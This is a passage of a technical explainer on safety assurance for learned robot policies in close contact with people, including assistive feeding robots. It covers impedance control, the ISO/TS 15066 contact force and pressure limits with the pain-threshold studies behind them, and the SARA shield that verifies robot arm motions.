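# Safety assurance for learned robot policies in close physical contact with people

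## Learned robots that touch people, and what safety assurance means

Some robots have to touch people to do their job. They feed, wash, dress or groom people who cannot do these things alone, and surgical robots operate on patients. Engineers used to program these robots' motions by hand, but increasingly they train a learned policy instead. A learned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings to robot motions and gets its behaviour from data or simulation. Safety assurance means gathering evidence that a machine is safe enough for a stated use, and arguing from that evidence in a way others can check. This is hard for learned robots that touch people because nobody can inspect a learned policy as they would ordinary code, and because the user wants the contact that most robot safety rules try to prevent.

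*Feel the Bite* (Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that places food inside the mouth. Thirteen people who need help to eat tried it, and nine of them could not lean forward to take a bite from a waiting fork. One was a 44-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis who has limited movement in her head and neck, and whose muscle spasms move her toward the utensil. Once the fork has passed her teeth, she cannot turn aside if the arm is a centimetre off or a spasm occurs. A human carer would respond by pulling the fork back quickly if it was still outside her mouth, but would let it move with her head if it was inside. The robot has a fraction of a second to make the same distinction.

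### The layers of a contact robot

This arm has two cameras on its wrist, one above and one below the utensil, because the utensil hides much of the mouth from any single camera. A force sensor measures how hard the mouth pushes back against the utensil.

The policy turns such readings into motion. According to Zhang and Deng (2026) in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, the policy in nearly all current work outputs the hand's next position, rather than a force, 5 to 50 times a second. Large networks need 50 to 300 milliseconds to compute an output, so many policies produce a chunk of positions from one observation, enough for half a second to two seconds of movement. While the arm executes the chunk, the policy receives no information about what happens at the mouth.

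A servo controller beneath the policy compares the target position with the arm's actual position, up to a thousand times a second, and converts the difference into motor torque. A plain servo pushes harder the further the arm is from its target, and it cannot distinguish a mouth from an obstacle. Builders of contact robots therefore prefer impedance control, a low-level method that makes the arm behave like a spring and damper, so that it yields when pushed. The review *Variable impedance control and learning* (2020) traces the idea to Hogan's work of 1985. Impedance control requires motors that can deliver a commanded torque accurately. Many industrial arms cannot do this, so engineers instead measure the contact force at the wrist and shift the position target to match, which is called admittance control.

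The last safety layer stops the robot. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) describes a feeding robot used in a cafeteria, offices and one user's home. Its software aborts a movement toward the face when the measured force passes 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. A separate watchdog program checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and stop button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. While these checks pass, it broadcasts an all-clear signal. The arm stops if it receives no signal for half a second, so it also stops if the watchdog crashes. A related design in *An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System* (Gordon, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) adds a utensil holder that snaps under excessive load, leaving only a silicone tip in the mouth.

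The stop button sits near the user's head. For users who cannot move their head, an experimenter sits alongside with a switch that cuts the power. This works in a study, but it leaves open how such a person would stop the robot when alone at home. Cutting power can also be dangerous, because an unpowered arm may drop. The PR2 robot in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) has springs that counterbalance its arms for this reason.

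These robots rely less on learning than one might expect. In Nanavati and colleagues' system, a neural network outlines the food and a learned rule picks one of seven ways to spear it, but ordinary code computes the straight path to the mouth. In *Embodiment Meets Environment*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a large learned policy for cutting and peeling food but a library of preset skills for feeding. They think learned models for physical caregiving are not yet mature enough to include in their experiments, even as a comparison.

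### How a position error becomes a force on skin

The usual form of the impedance law appears in *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026):

F = K(x_d − x) + D(v_d − v)

Here x_d is the position the policy commands, x is the arm's actual position, and v_d and v are the corresponding velocities. K is the stiffness of the virtual spring and D is its damping. When the arm presses steadily against something and the target position is fixed, the damping term is zero and the force equals the stiffness times the position error.

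Suppose the policy misjudges where the mouth is and sets its target one centimetre beyond the hard palate, which barely gives. The fork presses with 2 N at a soft setting of 200 newtons per metre, but the same error produces 20 N at a stiff setting of 2,000. Action chunks can make the error much larger. If the target keeps advancing at 5 centimetres a second for one second after the fork meets the palate, the target ends up 5 centimetres beyond it.

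| Distance of the target beyond the contact point | Force at 200 N/m | Force at 2,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 1 N | 10 N |
| 1 cm | 2 N | 20 N |
| 5 cm | 10 N | 100 N |

Softer tissue lowers these figures because a cheek acts as a second spring in series with the robot's. A cheek as stiff as the controller would halve the force. The area of contact matters as much. A force of two newtons produces a pressure of 20 kilopascals through a spoon touching one square centimetre, and 1,000 kilopascals through fork tines touching two square millimetres.

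Both stiffness and error therefore need an upper bound, as Cufino, Mariniello and colleagues point out in *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026). They consider the bound on the error more critical. The energy in the virtual spring is half the stiffness times the error squared. A 10 N push stores 0.025 joules at the stiff setting with a 5-millimetre error, and 0.25 joules at the soft setting with a 5-centimetre error. When whatever was resisting gives way, the soft arm lurches further. Their controller caps the error at a fixed maximum. With a cap of one centimetre, an arm at the soft setting could not press steadily with more than 2 N, however wrong the policy was.

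That is a strong property because it holds even if nobody understands the network, but it covers only slow pressing. In a collision, the arm's moving mass adds to the load, which the numerical limits on contact have to cover separately. A soft arm may also fail at its task. On two tasks with objects, unscrewing a bottle cap and sliding a part along a groove, Cufino and colleagues raised the success rate from 52% to 90% by stiffening the arm whenever it met resistance. That rule should not be applied to people without thought, because the resistance a dressing robot meets may come from an elbow that does not straighten.

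### How policies learn, and why nobody can check one by reading it

Reinforcement learning is one of three recurring training methods. Software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts the network to increase that reward. This usually happens in simulation because the early attempts are erratic. *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2025) gives ethics and safety as reasons for simulating the head and jaw before trying variations on real users. A designer can subtract reward for high forces, but the policy may still learn to press hard when the reward for finishing outweighs the penalty. The simulated person also differs from the real one, a mismatch known as the sim-to-real gap.

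Imitation learning trains a network on recorded human demonstrations. The resulting policy tends to work in situations close to those demonstrated, but small errors can move the arm into positions that the demonstrations don't cover.

A vision-language-action model is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motions. These models are appealing because they can be used for a wide range of tasks, but they need a lot of training data. Wu and colleagues note that RT-1, an early example, needed about 130,000 demonstrations collected over 17 months. They add that most such data come from places without people, and that the people who most need a robot's help appear least in the data. These models also lack precision at the moment of contact, so *Assistron* (2026) has a person correct the motion with a joystick.

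A reviewer can check whether a hand-written controller stops at 1 N by finding the line of code that sets the limit. A network instead has millions or billions of numerical weights, none of which stands for "mouth" or "stop", and the practical way to learn what it does with a given picture is to run it on that picture. There are too many possible pictures to test them all. A small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 values, each with 256 levels, so the number of possible images has more than two million digits. Mathematicians can prove properties of some networks, but a proof needs an exact description of the inputs it covers, and no formula describes every picture of a mouth about to close. Some policies are also random. The one that Cufino and colleagues use starts each chunk from random noise, so the same scene can lead to different motions on different tries.

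The remaining option is testing, but a test result applies only to the people and setting tested. Jenamani and colleagues trained a classifier to identify contact with the utensil, from its first tenth of a second, as an accidental bump, a guiding tongue, a spasm or a bite. The training data came from 3,072 contacts with six people, none of whom had a mobility limitation. The classifier scored 0.90 on new contacts from the same six people and 0.87 on a person outside the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed events and false alarms. In a later study with 14 other participants, a less controlled setting and some changes to the robot, the score fell to 0.72. Those participants had no mobility limitations either, and imitated spasms after coaching from an occupational therapist. With the 13 care recipients, the researchers measured comfort, perceived safety and acceptance,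 so the classifier's accuracy on real spasms is still unknown.

One common response is to leave the policy opaque and enforce hard limits in a simpler part of the system. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) separates semantic safety, which is choosing a sensible plan, from physical contact safety, which is keeping force, speed and contact region within limits. It finds that today's vision-language-action models contribute to semantic safety, while physical safety still comes from compliant control underneath them, or from a shield that checks each proposed action and replaces any it cannot prove safe. This division is sensible but incomplete. A force of half a newton is harmless on the lip but dangerous on the eye, and a force limit alone will not keep a fork away from the eye. The robot also has to recognise the face correctly, and in practice it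 relies on another learned component to do so.

### Verification, validation and certification

In safety engineering, harm is injury or damage to health, a hazard is anything that could cause harm, and risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. For the woman in the feeding study, the hazard is a utensil on a powered arm, and one possible harm is a torn palate. Her spasms make that harm more likely, and a silicone tip on the utensil makes it less severe.

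Verification checks whether a machine meets its specification. If the specification requires the arm to stop above 1 N near the face, an engineer can test this by pressing a force gauge against the fork a few hundred times. Validation checks whether a machine that meets its specification is right for its users in the place where they will use it. A machine can pass the first check and fail the second. Jenamani and colleagues compared four control rules with participants who played someone who can chew only on one side and guides the food there with the tongue. One rule treated any contact as a bite, so it withdrew the utensil at the first touch. It worked as specified, but participants found it the least satisfying of the four.

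Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product meets published requirements. Approval by a university ethics board, which these feeding studies had, permits an experiment under supervision but does not declare the robot fit for sale. Learning complicates all three activities because the product may change after it is tested. In the robot of Nanavati and colleagues, the rule that chooses how to spear food keeps updating during use, so the version an inspector tests differs slightly from the version in use a month later. Any safety case, the structured argument that such a robot is acceptably safe, has to state which version it covers.

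### When contact is the purpose

Zhang and colleagues call a robot task contact-rich when it requires sustained and changing contact in which motion and force depend on each other. Picking up a cup is not contact-rich because the grip stays fixed once the hand has closed. They sort the research into assembly and insertion, surface work such as grinding and wiping, object manipulation, and physical human–robot interaction, which includes feeding, dressing, bathing and ultrasound scanning. Massage falls partly under surface work. In all four groups, the governing equations switch abruptly when contact begins, slips or ends, so a safety proof that holds for motion in free space may fail once the robot makes contact.

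In assembly, failure means a jammed or broken part. When the contact is with a person, Zhang and colleagues also raise concerns about unpredictable behaviour, the ethics of sensing and whether the person feels safe. Assembly and insertion are the most common tasks in the work they review, so much of the evidence for safe learning methods comes from fitting parts together, such as pegs into holes.

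Factory safety practice does not fully transfer either. When a worker and a robot arm share a bench, contact is usually an accident; the arm stops and the worker steps back. A person in bed or strapped into a wheelchair may be unable to step back, and stopping is not always safe. During a spasm, an arm that freezes inside a person's mouth is more dangerous than one that moves with the head. Skin slides over bone, and older people's skin tears easily. Cloth folds, snags and hides the limb beneath it from the camera. Many people with a spinal cord injury feel little or nothing below the injury, so they may not feel or report it if a robot washing their legs presses too hard.

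Injury, pain, discomfort and loss of dignity are separate harms, and measuring one may reveal little about the others. In the campus study by Nanavati and colleagues, four of the five participants and the disabled co-researcher who took part with them agreed that they were confident they would stay safe while eating with the robot. Their answers are evidence about trust, but six people eating one meal each are too few to reveal a rare injury. Gordon and colleagues describe accidental contact between fork and mouth as only mildly uncomfortable, which is less reassuring for someone who eats that way three times a day than it is for a demonstration.

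Dignity is harder to measure, and it can determine whether people use a robot. "For a long time, I would only let my mom feed me," another disabled co-researcher told Nanavati and colleagues. Being fed by others made him so uncomfortable that he had sometimes gone without food. The co-researcher who took the robot home did not want it near his eyes, so when poor lighting interfered with its face detection, he steered it to his mouth himself. Protecting dignity can also mean giving up information that would help prevent injury. For ethical reasons, one bathing system in the survey by Zhang and colleagues senses the body with only a laser scanner, which provides less detail than a camera would.

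## How much force is allowed: the ISO/TS 15066 contact limits

Most numerical limits on how hard a robot may touch a person trace back to ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers industrial arms that share a workspace with people. One of its four modes of operation, power and force limiting, allows contact as long as force, pressure or energy stays below set limits. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), the specification is still the main technical guideline in the field. Its limits suit learned policies in one respect, because an engineer can measure the force of a collision without knowing anything about the controller.

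### Where the numbers came from

The first figures came from Germany's statutory accident insurers, represented by their umbrella body, DGUV. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, its research institute searched the literature and injury databases, then set reference limits for impact force, clamping force and pressure on a simple model of the body. The insurers issued these as recommendations in 2009. DGUV and the University of Mainz also measured pain directly. The Mainz researchers pressed a small plunger against 100 volunteers at 29 places on the body, increasing the pressure until each person felt pain.

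*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) explains that the specification's pressure limits come from the Mainz tests, while its limits for blunt contact come from the literature search and are only preliminary. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why ISO based the limits on pain. Nobody had accurate data on the loads that cause mild injuries, partly because it is unethical to injure volunteers to get them. Pain also normally starts before injury does, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone.

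In February 2025 ISO moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot installations. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application, including the tool, workpiece and program as well as the arm, can be validated as collaborative. The same reasoning applies in care, where an arm holding a sponge is a different hazard from the same arm holding a fork. The contact limits are now in Annex M and a validation procedure is in Annex N. Both annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance rather than requirements.

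In a note in *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), ISO said it expected the numbers to change. In June 2025 it started a successor project, ISO 15066-1, to cover biomechanical thresholds and the data behind them. Its title, *Collaborative Safety - Physical contact with robots or moving machine parts*, is not limited to industrial robots. ISO referred a parallel draft on contact with machinery in general, *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* (2025), back to its committee, and the draft was still unpublished in February 2026.

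### Force, pressure and time

The 29 locations run from the middle of the forehead to the calf, and several are on the hand because workers' hands are often near the robot. Each location has a force limit and a pressure limit, and a contact must stay within both. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists the 2016 values for sustained clamping. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) gives energy limits from the final draft of the 2025 standard. These limits cover the first impact, and each applies to a whole body part (the hand, lower arm, chest or face).

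| Body location | Sustained force | Sustained pressure | Impact energy, blunt contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand (non-dominant) | 140 N | 190 N/cm² | 0.49 J |
| Forearm muscle | 160 N | 180 N/cm² | 1.3 J |
| Breastbone | 140 N | 120 N/cm² | 1.6 J |
| Jaw muscle | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | 0.11 J |

The 65 N force limit is a heavy load for the jaw, roughly the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object. The pressure limit can be far stricter. The fork tines in the earlier example press with 2 N, only 3% of the force limit, but produce 100 N/cm², just under the jaw's pressure limit. For an evenly loaded contact on the jaw, the pressure limit is the stricter of the two when the contact area is below about 0.6 cm², and the force limit is stricter above that.

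The force limits also depend on how long the contact lasts. Transient contact is taken to be the first half second of an impact, and quasi-static contact is the sustained pressing or squeezing that may follow. Except for the head, the transient limit is twice the quasi-static one, so a hand may receive a peak of 280 N and the back a peak of 420 N. Doubling is a reasonable average. For blunt surfaces, Behrens and colleagues found that people tolerated 1.8 times as much force in an impact as in clamping, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the part of the body.

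### From energy to speed

To set a speed limit, an engineer needs to link force to the energy of the moving arm. Suppose the robot strikes a body part in constrained contact, meaning that the part is clamped and cannot move away. The arm has an effective mass m, the mass a person would feel when struck by that point of the robot moving in that direction. At speed v it carries the energy

T = ½mv²

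Treat the body part as a spring of stiffness K. With nowhere else to go, the energy compresses the tissue by a distance x, and at the deepest point the arm has stopped:

T = ½Kx²

Solving for the distance gives x = √(2T/K). The force in a spring is Kx, so the peak force is

F = K√(2T/K) = √(2KT)

ISO/TS 15066 lists the stiffness of the hand as 75 N/mm. At that stiffness, a 0.49 J impact compresses the hand by 3.6 mm and produces a peak force of 271 N, just under the 280 N limit. The same energy would produce a higher peak force on a stiffer body part, because the robot arm would stop over a shorter distance.

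Rearranging the first equation gives the highest permitted speed, v = √(2T/m). Thumm and colleagues tested an arm with a calculated effective mass of 4.26 kilograms at the point of contact.

| Contact with a clamped body part | Energy limit | Highest speed at 4.26 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface on the hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Blunt surface on the face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Edge on any of these body parts | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

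The standard also offers a reduced-speed mode that treats any contact below 0.25 metres a second as safe. At that speed, the 4.26-kilogram arm carries 0.13 J, which is well within the limit for a blunt blow to the hand but slightly over the limit for the face and more than six times the limit for an edge. An arm with an effective mass above about 16 kilograms would exceed even the hand limit. Thumm and colleagues reject the mode as a general guarantee because it fails for heavy robots and permits only blunt shapes.

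Sharp tools are the harder problem for care, which uses forks, combs and scissors. ISO sets no force limits for sharp contact. The 0.02 J figure comes from an experiment on tissue outside the living body, which found that the ISO limits were too high to prevent skin damage from edges when the body part was clamped. To use such figures, Thumm and colleagues had to assume that human skin resembles the skin of dew claws, the small vestigial toes on some animals' feet. It is an open question whether this assumption holds for an 85-year-old's forearm, and the figures could well be too high to be safe.

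A body part that can move away absorbs much less of the contact energy. The edge limit for a free hand is 0.375 J, nearly 19 times the limit for a clamped hand, and the shield in the next section uses this difference when it enforces limits during motion. The difference helps less when someone's head rests against a pillow, because the pillow may hold the head in place much as a table holds a worker's hand.

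### Measuring a collision

To check a real robot, an engineer drives it into a force sensor mounted on a spring. The spring is roughly as stiff as ISO specifies for the body part, and a film on the surface can record how the pressure spreads. The device plots force against time and compares the peak in the first phase with the transient limit, and the later, steadier force with the quasi-static limit. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring forces and pressures* (2023) describes how to build and use such instruments.

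Measurement matters because calculation can be badly wrong. The 2016 specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the total mass of its moving parts, plus whatever load it carries. It then combines that figure with the mass of the body part, using the relation for two objects that are both free to move:

1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body, and F = v√(μK)

If the body part is clamped, its mass counts as infinite, so μ equals the robot's mass and the formula reduces to the energy rule above. If a 0.6-kilogram hand is free to move, μ is below 0.6 kilograms however heavy the robot is.

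An engineer therefore has to know which case applies, and the 2016 text is unclear. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out in *ISO/TS 15066* that the text first defines transient contact as contact that the person can recoil from, and later adds that the contact must be short. A robot that hits a hand lying on a table and pulls back at once fits neither definition properly, because the contact is short but the hand cannot recoil.

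The permitted speed is three to four times higher under the reading that treats the hand as free to move than under the one that treats it as immovable. Kirschner and colleagues did the assessment for four commercial arms, from KUKA, Techman, Universal Robots and Franka Emika. When they treated the hand as free because the contact was short, the formula allowed 1.25 to 1.29 m/s. They did not test those speeds because they expected forces above 500 N, more than their measuring device could take. When they treated the hand as immovable, the formula allowed only 0.28 to 0.40 m/s.

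Even under the cautious reading, the arms exceeded the limit. At speeds that should have produced exactly 280 N on the hand, the four arms produced 289 to 427 N at a point near the robot's base and 228 to 292 N farther out. For the back, the formula overestimated the force. It predicted 420 N, and the measured forces were more than 100 N lower.

One possible source of the error is the half-the-mass rule, which ignores the arm's posture and the direction of impact. For the Franka arm, the rule gives 5.54 kg, whereas a calculation from the arm's full dynamics gives 2.9 kg. But using the better estimate made the result worse, because the lower mass permitted a speed of 0.55 m/s, at which the arm struck the simulated hand with up to 413 N. The formula treats the robot as a loose object that gives up its energy and stops, but a real arm's motors may keep pushing until the controller detects the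 contact and brakes. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that engineers should measure these forces rather than calculate them.

The final draft of the new ISO 10218-2 separates the two ideas more clearly. Thumm and colleagues explain that it classes contact as either constrained or unconstrained, and that each kind can have a transient phase and a quasi-static phase. The clearer wording doesn't reduce the work of testing. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that finding safe speeds for three contact points and two body parts takes more than five hours, and an engineer has to repeat the work whenever the installation changes.

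A programmed arm repeats its path, so testing it at the most likely contact points covers most of what it will do. But a learned policy may take a new path each time, so a few measured collisions are strong evidence that it will stay within the contact limits only if a simpler control layer beneath it caps the arm's speed and force everywhere.

### How well the limits match human pain

Behrens and colleagues ran the broadest check on the limits, with 112 volunteers of working age. They tested clamping and impact, each with a blunt and a semi-sharp surface. The blunt surface was a foam disc 3 centimetres across, and the semi-sharp one was an aluminium square 14 millimetres wide with rounded edges. In the clamping tests, an operator turned a crank that pushed the surface into the body at 1 millimetre a second, and the volunteer pressed a switch at the first slight pain. In the impact tests,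 a pendulum struck the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer said stop. Sleep masks and headphones kept people from tensing their muscles before a blow.

The team tested 28 of the 29 locations. Its doctors ruled out the neck muscle because of the nearby nerves, so the neck limit is an estimate scaled up from the temple. No volunteer took every test, and the figures for semi-sharp clamping come from eleven people.

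The limits that came out of this work describe the 75th percentile, the same level that ISO uses for its pressure limits. It is easy to misread this as protecting 75% of people from pain. It means the reverse: about three people in four feel pain at or below the limit. The fitted model shows how much depends on that choice, and on who is in the group:

ln y = β₀ + β₁x + α ln(q/(1 − q))

Here y is the force limit, x is the share of men in the group and q is the share of people who feel pain at or below y. For blunt clamping of the breastbone, β₀ is 3.61, β₁ is 0.64 and α is 0.30. At the 75th percentile, the limit is about 80 N for a group with 70% men, which Behrens and colleagues assumed for a factory, and 51 N for an all-female group. If only one woman in ten feels pain, the limit is about 19 N, but this figure is rough because only 13 women took part in the test. At the 2016 limit of 140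 N, the model predicts pain in about 95% of the factory group. The factory mix is a poor default for care homes, where most people are women.

Korean researchers have run similar trials. Han and colleagues (2022) pressed a soft cylinder against 40 healthy men in their twenties at all 29 locations. The study's values below are also 75th percentiles.

| Sustained force on | 2016 limit | Behrens and colleagues | Han and colleagues (2022) |
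|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand (non-dominant) | 140 N | 150 N | 96 N |
| Forearm muscle | 160 N | 100 N | 45 N |
| Breastbone | 140 N | 80 N | 50 N |
| Jaw muscle | 65 N | 40 N | 36 N |

In both studies, the 2016 force limits for the forearm, chest and face are well above the force at which pain begins. Their results for the hand conflict, and their figures for the forearm differ by more than a factor of two.

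The pressure limits are more doubtful. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz test on their group of eleven with an identical plunger, and the Mainz thresholds were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs. For the abdomen, the Mainz threshold was nearly seven times as high, at 335 N/cm² compared with 49 N/cm². They doubt the Mainz figure because soft abdominal tissue spreads a load evenly, so 335 N/cm² would imply a force of around 335 N, but the Mainz researchers had reported a force threshold there of 36 N. Eleven people are a small group, but the pressures that Park and colleagues measured on 90 Korean men were much closer to Behrens's results than to the Mainz ones, differing from them by 20% on average.

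Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers ask people to report. Park and colleagues asked volunteers to report when their pain reached 4 to 5 out of 10, which they described as about half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. Three years later, Han and colleagues at the same university asked volunteers to report when pressure first became mildly painful. The 75th percentile threshold at the back of the hand was 234 N/cm² in the first trial and 148 N/cm² in the second. The instructions may not explain the whole difference, because the men in the second trial were younger on average and Park and colleagues had found lower thresholds in men under 30.

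Impact tests vary just as much. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a 13-kilogram pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 young men, who were free to recoil. The 75th-percentile pain threshold for the thigh was 311 N with a rounded cylinder and 255 N with a wedge. Behrens and colleagues had found 204 N using a small disc, with the leg strapped in place. All three values are below the ISO limit of 440 N.

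This doesn't mean that the limits allow serious injury to healthy adults. Behrens and colleagues saw no injuries, and they cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first causes pain. In 2022 Han and colleagues increased the force until the men could bear no more, at 110 N on the jaw and 246 N on the breastbone, and saw only a few minor bruises. Both groups suggest that future standards might allow forces above the onset of pain, because pain limits make factory robots slow. There is less reason for speed in a care home, and the margin between pain and injury may be smaller there.

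### From accidental contact to care

The 2025 standard covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. The 2016 specification does not apply to non-industrial robots, though it states that its principles may be useful elsewhere. Both concern unwanted contact. Fraunhofer IFF's *Biomechanical Thresholds from Other Applications (KAN Study)* holds that a risk assessment must distinguish desired contact from a collision, and that the load must be tolerable in both.

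The volunteers were very different from the people care robots serve. Han and colleagues (2022) excluded anyone with diabetes, a past stroke, a nervous-system or musculoskeletal disease, or abnormal sensation, all of which are common among people who need help eating or washing. Behrens and colleagues excluded people over 67 and those with existing conditions that could cause complications or bias the results. These precautions were appropriate for experiments that deliberately hurt people, but they mean the studies did not measure the pain and injury thresholds of frail people.

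For such users, pain may also be a poor proxy for injury. Pain limits are based on the assumption that people feel pain before their tissue is damaged. Someone with no sensation in the legs feels no pain there, yet the skin can still tear. Age may also narrow the margin between pain and injury. Park and colleagues found that pain thresholds rose with age among men of 20 to 50, and skin becomes easier to damage later in life. If thresholds keep rising past 50, an older person might first feel pain at a higher load than a young volunteer would, and that load might already be dangerous.

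Physical care also loads the body in ways the tests did not cover. The clamping tests lasted seconds, but a robot's hand may support a person's heel for many minutes. Washing and combing rub the skin, but the ISO test method excludes friction and shearing, and the clamping device that Behrens and colleagues used could measure only a straight push. A blow that leaves no mark once may still cause harm if it is repeated on the same spot three times a day for a month. The 29 locations do not include the eyes, lips, palate or throat, so ISO sets no limit for a feeding robot's contact with the inside of the mouth.

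For intended contact, the ISO limits are often too high to be relevant. The feeding robot of Nanavati and colleagues aborts its approach to the face at 1 N, while the ISO limit for the jaw muscle is 65 N. The standard was written for factories, and nobody would accept a spoon that pressed that hard.

There is still a good case for using the limits, because care robots also hit people by accident. While the fork is at the user's mouth, the arm's elbow may hit the user's chest, and the mechanics are the same as in a factory collision. The limits also cover most of the body, and engineers can buy instruments to check whether a robot meets them. These tests apply to the arm's motion whatever kind of network produced it, whereas most evidence about a learned policy depends on the kind of network.

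The limits are most useful for ruling robots out. A robot that strikes harder than healthy adults can tolerate without pain should not be near someone with fragile skin, and no further study of frail people is needed to know that. Meeting the limits is much weaker evidence that a robot is safe. It is therefore sensible to treat the published values as a ceiling and set lower limits, based on a lower percentile of the pain thresholds, a sample with a realistic share of women and an extra margin for fragile skin. One bathing system discussed later already scales the limits down for comfort. A feeding robot could have one limit of about 1 N for the fork, because the task needs no more, and another, a reduced ISO value, for an elbow that hits the user's chest. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, has its own section below.

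## Shielding a learned policy: the SARA shield

Shielding is one way to limit every motion of a learned policy, including those nobody has tested. A small verified program, the shield, checks each action the policy proposes. If the shield can prove the action safe, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot does something the shield has already proved safe. Engineers have to verify only the shield, so they can retrain or replace the policy without redoing the proof.

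Training alone cannot give this assurance. Reward penalties have the weakness described earlier, and Thumm and Althoff (2022) note in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* that training with explicit constraints makes violations rare but does not rule them out. Their shield, developed at the Technical University of Munich, completely stops a robot arm before a person can come within its range. Thumm and colleagues later extended it to permit contact at safe energies and named the result SARA shield, for Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis.

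### Predicting every possible movement

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a system could get into within a given time. The shield works with a set X(t) that satisfies

X(t) ⊇ { χ(t; x₀, u, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, u ∈ U, w ∈ W }

Here χ is the system's state at time t if it starts at x₀, receives the inputs u and is subject to the disturbances w. The sets X₀, U and W contain every initial state, input and disturbance considered possible. In general nobody can compute the exact set on the right, so the shield uses a larger set that is certain to contain it. The larger set makes the robot more cautious than necessary but does not weaken the proof.

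A person's next movement is unknown, so the shield assumes only that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 metres a second. Suppose a tracker locates a hand to within 2 centimetres and reports its position 10 milliseconds late, and the arm needs 200 milliseconds to stop. By the time the arm stops, the hand could be anywhere within 0.02 + 1.6 × 0.21 ≈ 0.36 metres of its reported position. The set of positions the robot could occupy is much smaller, because the shield has the planned path and needs to allow only for a small tracking error.

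The shield encloses each limb and each robot link in a capsule, a cylinder with a half-sphere at either end. To find out whether two capsules overlap, it only has to compare the distance between their central line segments with the sum of their radii. This makes the method fast enough for real-time use. In simulation, the complete check took 0.41 milliseconds on average.

### The failsafe trajectory and the induction proof

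A policy may choose a new goal only a few times a second, while the shield runs far more often. On the real arm, SARA shield ran 167 times a second, or once every 6 milliseconds. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The shield plans an intended trajectory, which takes the arm one cycle closer to the policy's goal.
2. It appends a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the arm along the same path until it stands still.
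3. It checks the combined trajectory for every link and every body part, up to the moment the arm stops.
4. If the check succeeds, the arm carries out the intended step. If the check fails, the arm follows the most recent failsafe trajectory that passed.

A proof by induction shows that this works indefinitely. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at the start of some cycle the arm has a verified failsafe trajectory available. If the new check succeeds, the arm moves one step and has a new verified failsafe trajectory from the point where that step ends. If the check fails, the arm follows the old trajectory, which is still valid because its check covered every movement the person could make before the arm stopped. Either way, the arm starts the next cycle with a verified way to stop, and the same reasoning applies to every cycle after that.

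This argument does not depend on the policy, so the proof holds even for a policy that picks its goals at random. A stationary arm counts as safe in the proof, so the guarantee does not cover a person walking into it, which could still happen in Thumm and Althoff's simulations.

### Separating clamping from free contact

SARA shield also lets the arm keep moving when contact is possible, provided its energy is low enough. For each link, body part and time interval, a trajectory is acceptable if

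no contact is possible, or (clamping is impossible and T < T_free), or (clamping is possible and T < T_clamp)

T is the kinetic energy the link would have at contact. T_free and T_clamp are the limits for unconstrained and constrained contact, taken from the ISO standard and the skin experiments described above. A trajectory fails if any of its intervals does.

A robot can clamp a body part against its surroundings, such as a table, or between two of its own links. Assuming that clamping is possible whenever the person might touch the table would be too cautious, because someone working at a table might touch it at any moment. Thumm and colleagues therefore rule out clamping in three further cases: when the gap is wider than the body part, based on dimensions that 95% of people do not exceed; when every point on the link is moving away from the surface; and when the robot's joints are built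 so that the two links cannot trap anything. In the second case, checking only the link's nearest point is not enough, because that point can be moving away from the table while the far end swings down towards it. The shield therefore calculates a bound on the speed of every point in the capsule.

The gap test could give the wrong result when two hands lie on top of each other, because together they are thicker than either alone. When body parts might touch, the shield therefore treats them as one part with their combined thickness and the lowest of their energy limits.

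The energy calculation uses the arm's full dynamics instead of the half-the-mass rule:

Tᵢ = ½ q̇ᵀ Eᵢ B(q) Eᵢ q̇

Here q̇ lists the joint speeds and B(q) describes how the arm's mass is distributed in its current posture. Eᵢ excludes the joints beyond link i, so a spinning wrist is not counted when the elbow hits someone. For sharp shapes, the limits for free contact are based on skin injury rather than the onset of pain. The shield therefore lets a wedge-shaped tool strike a free hand with 2 joules, four times the limit for a blunt surface, and a care robot should not use that setting.

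### How much the robot could still do

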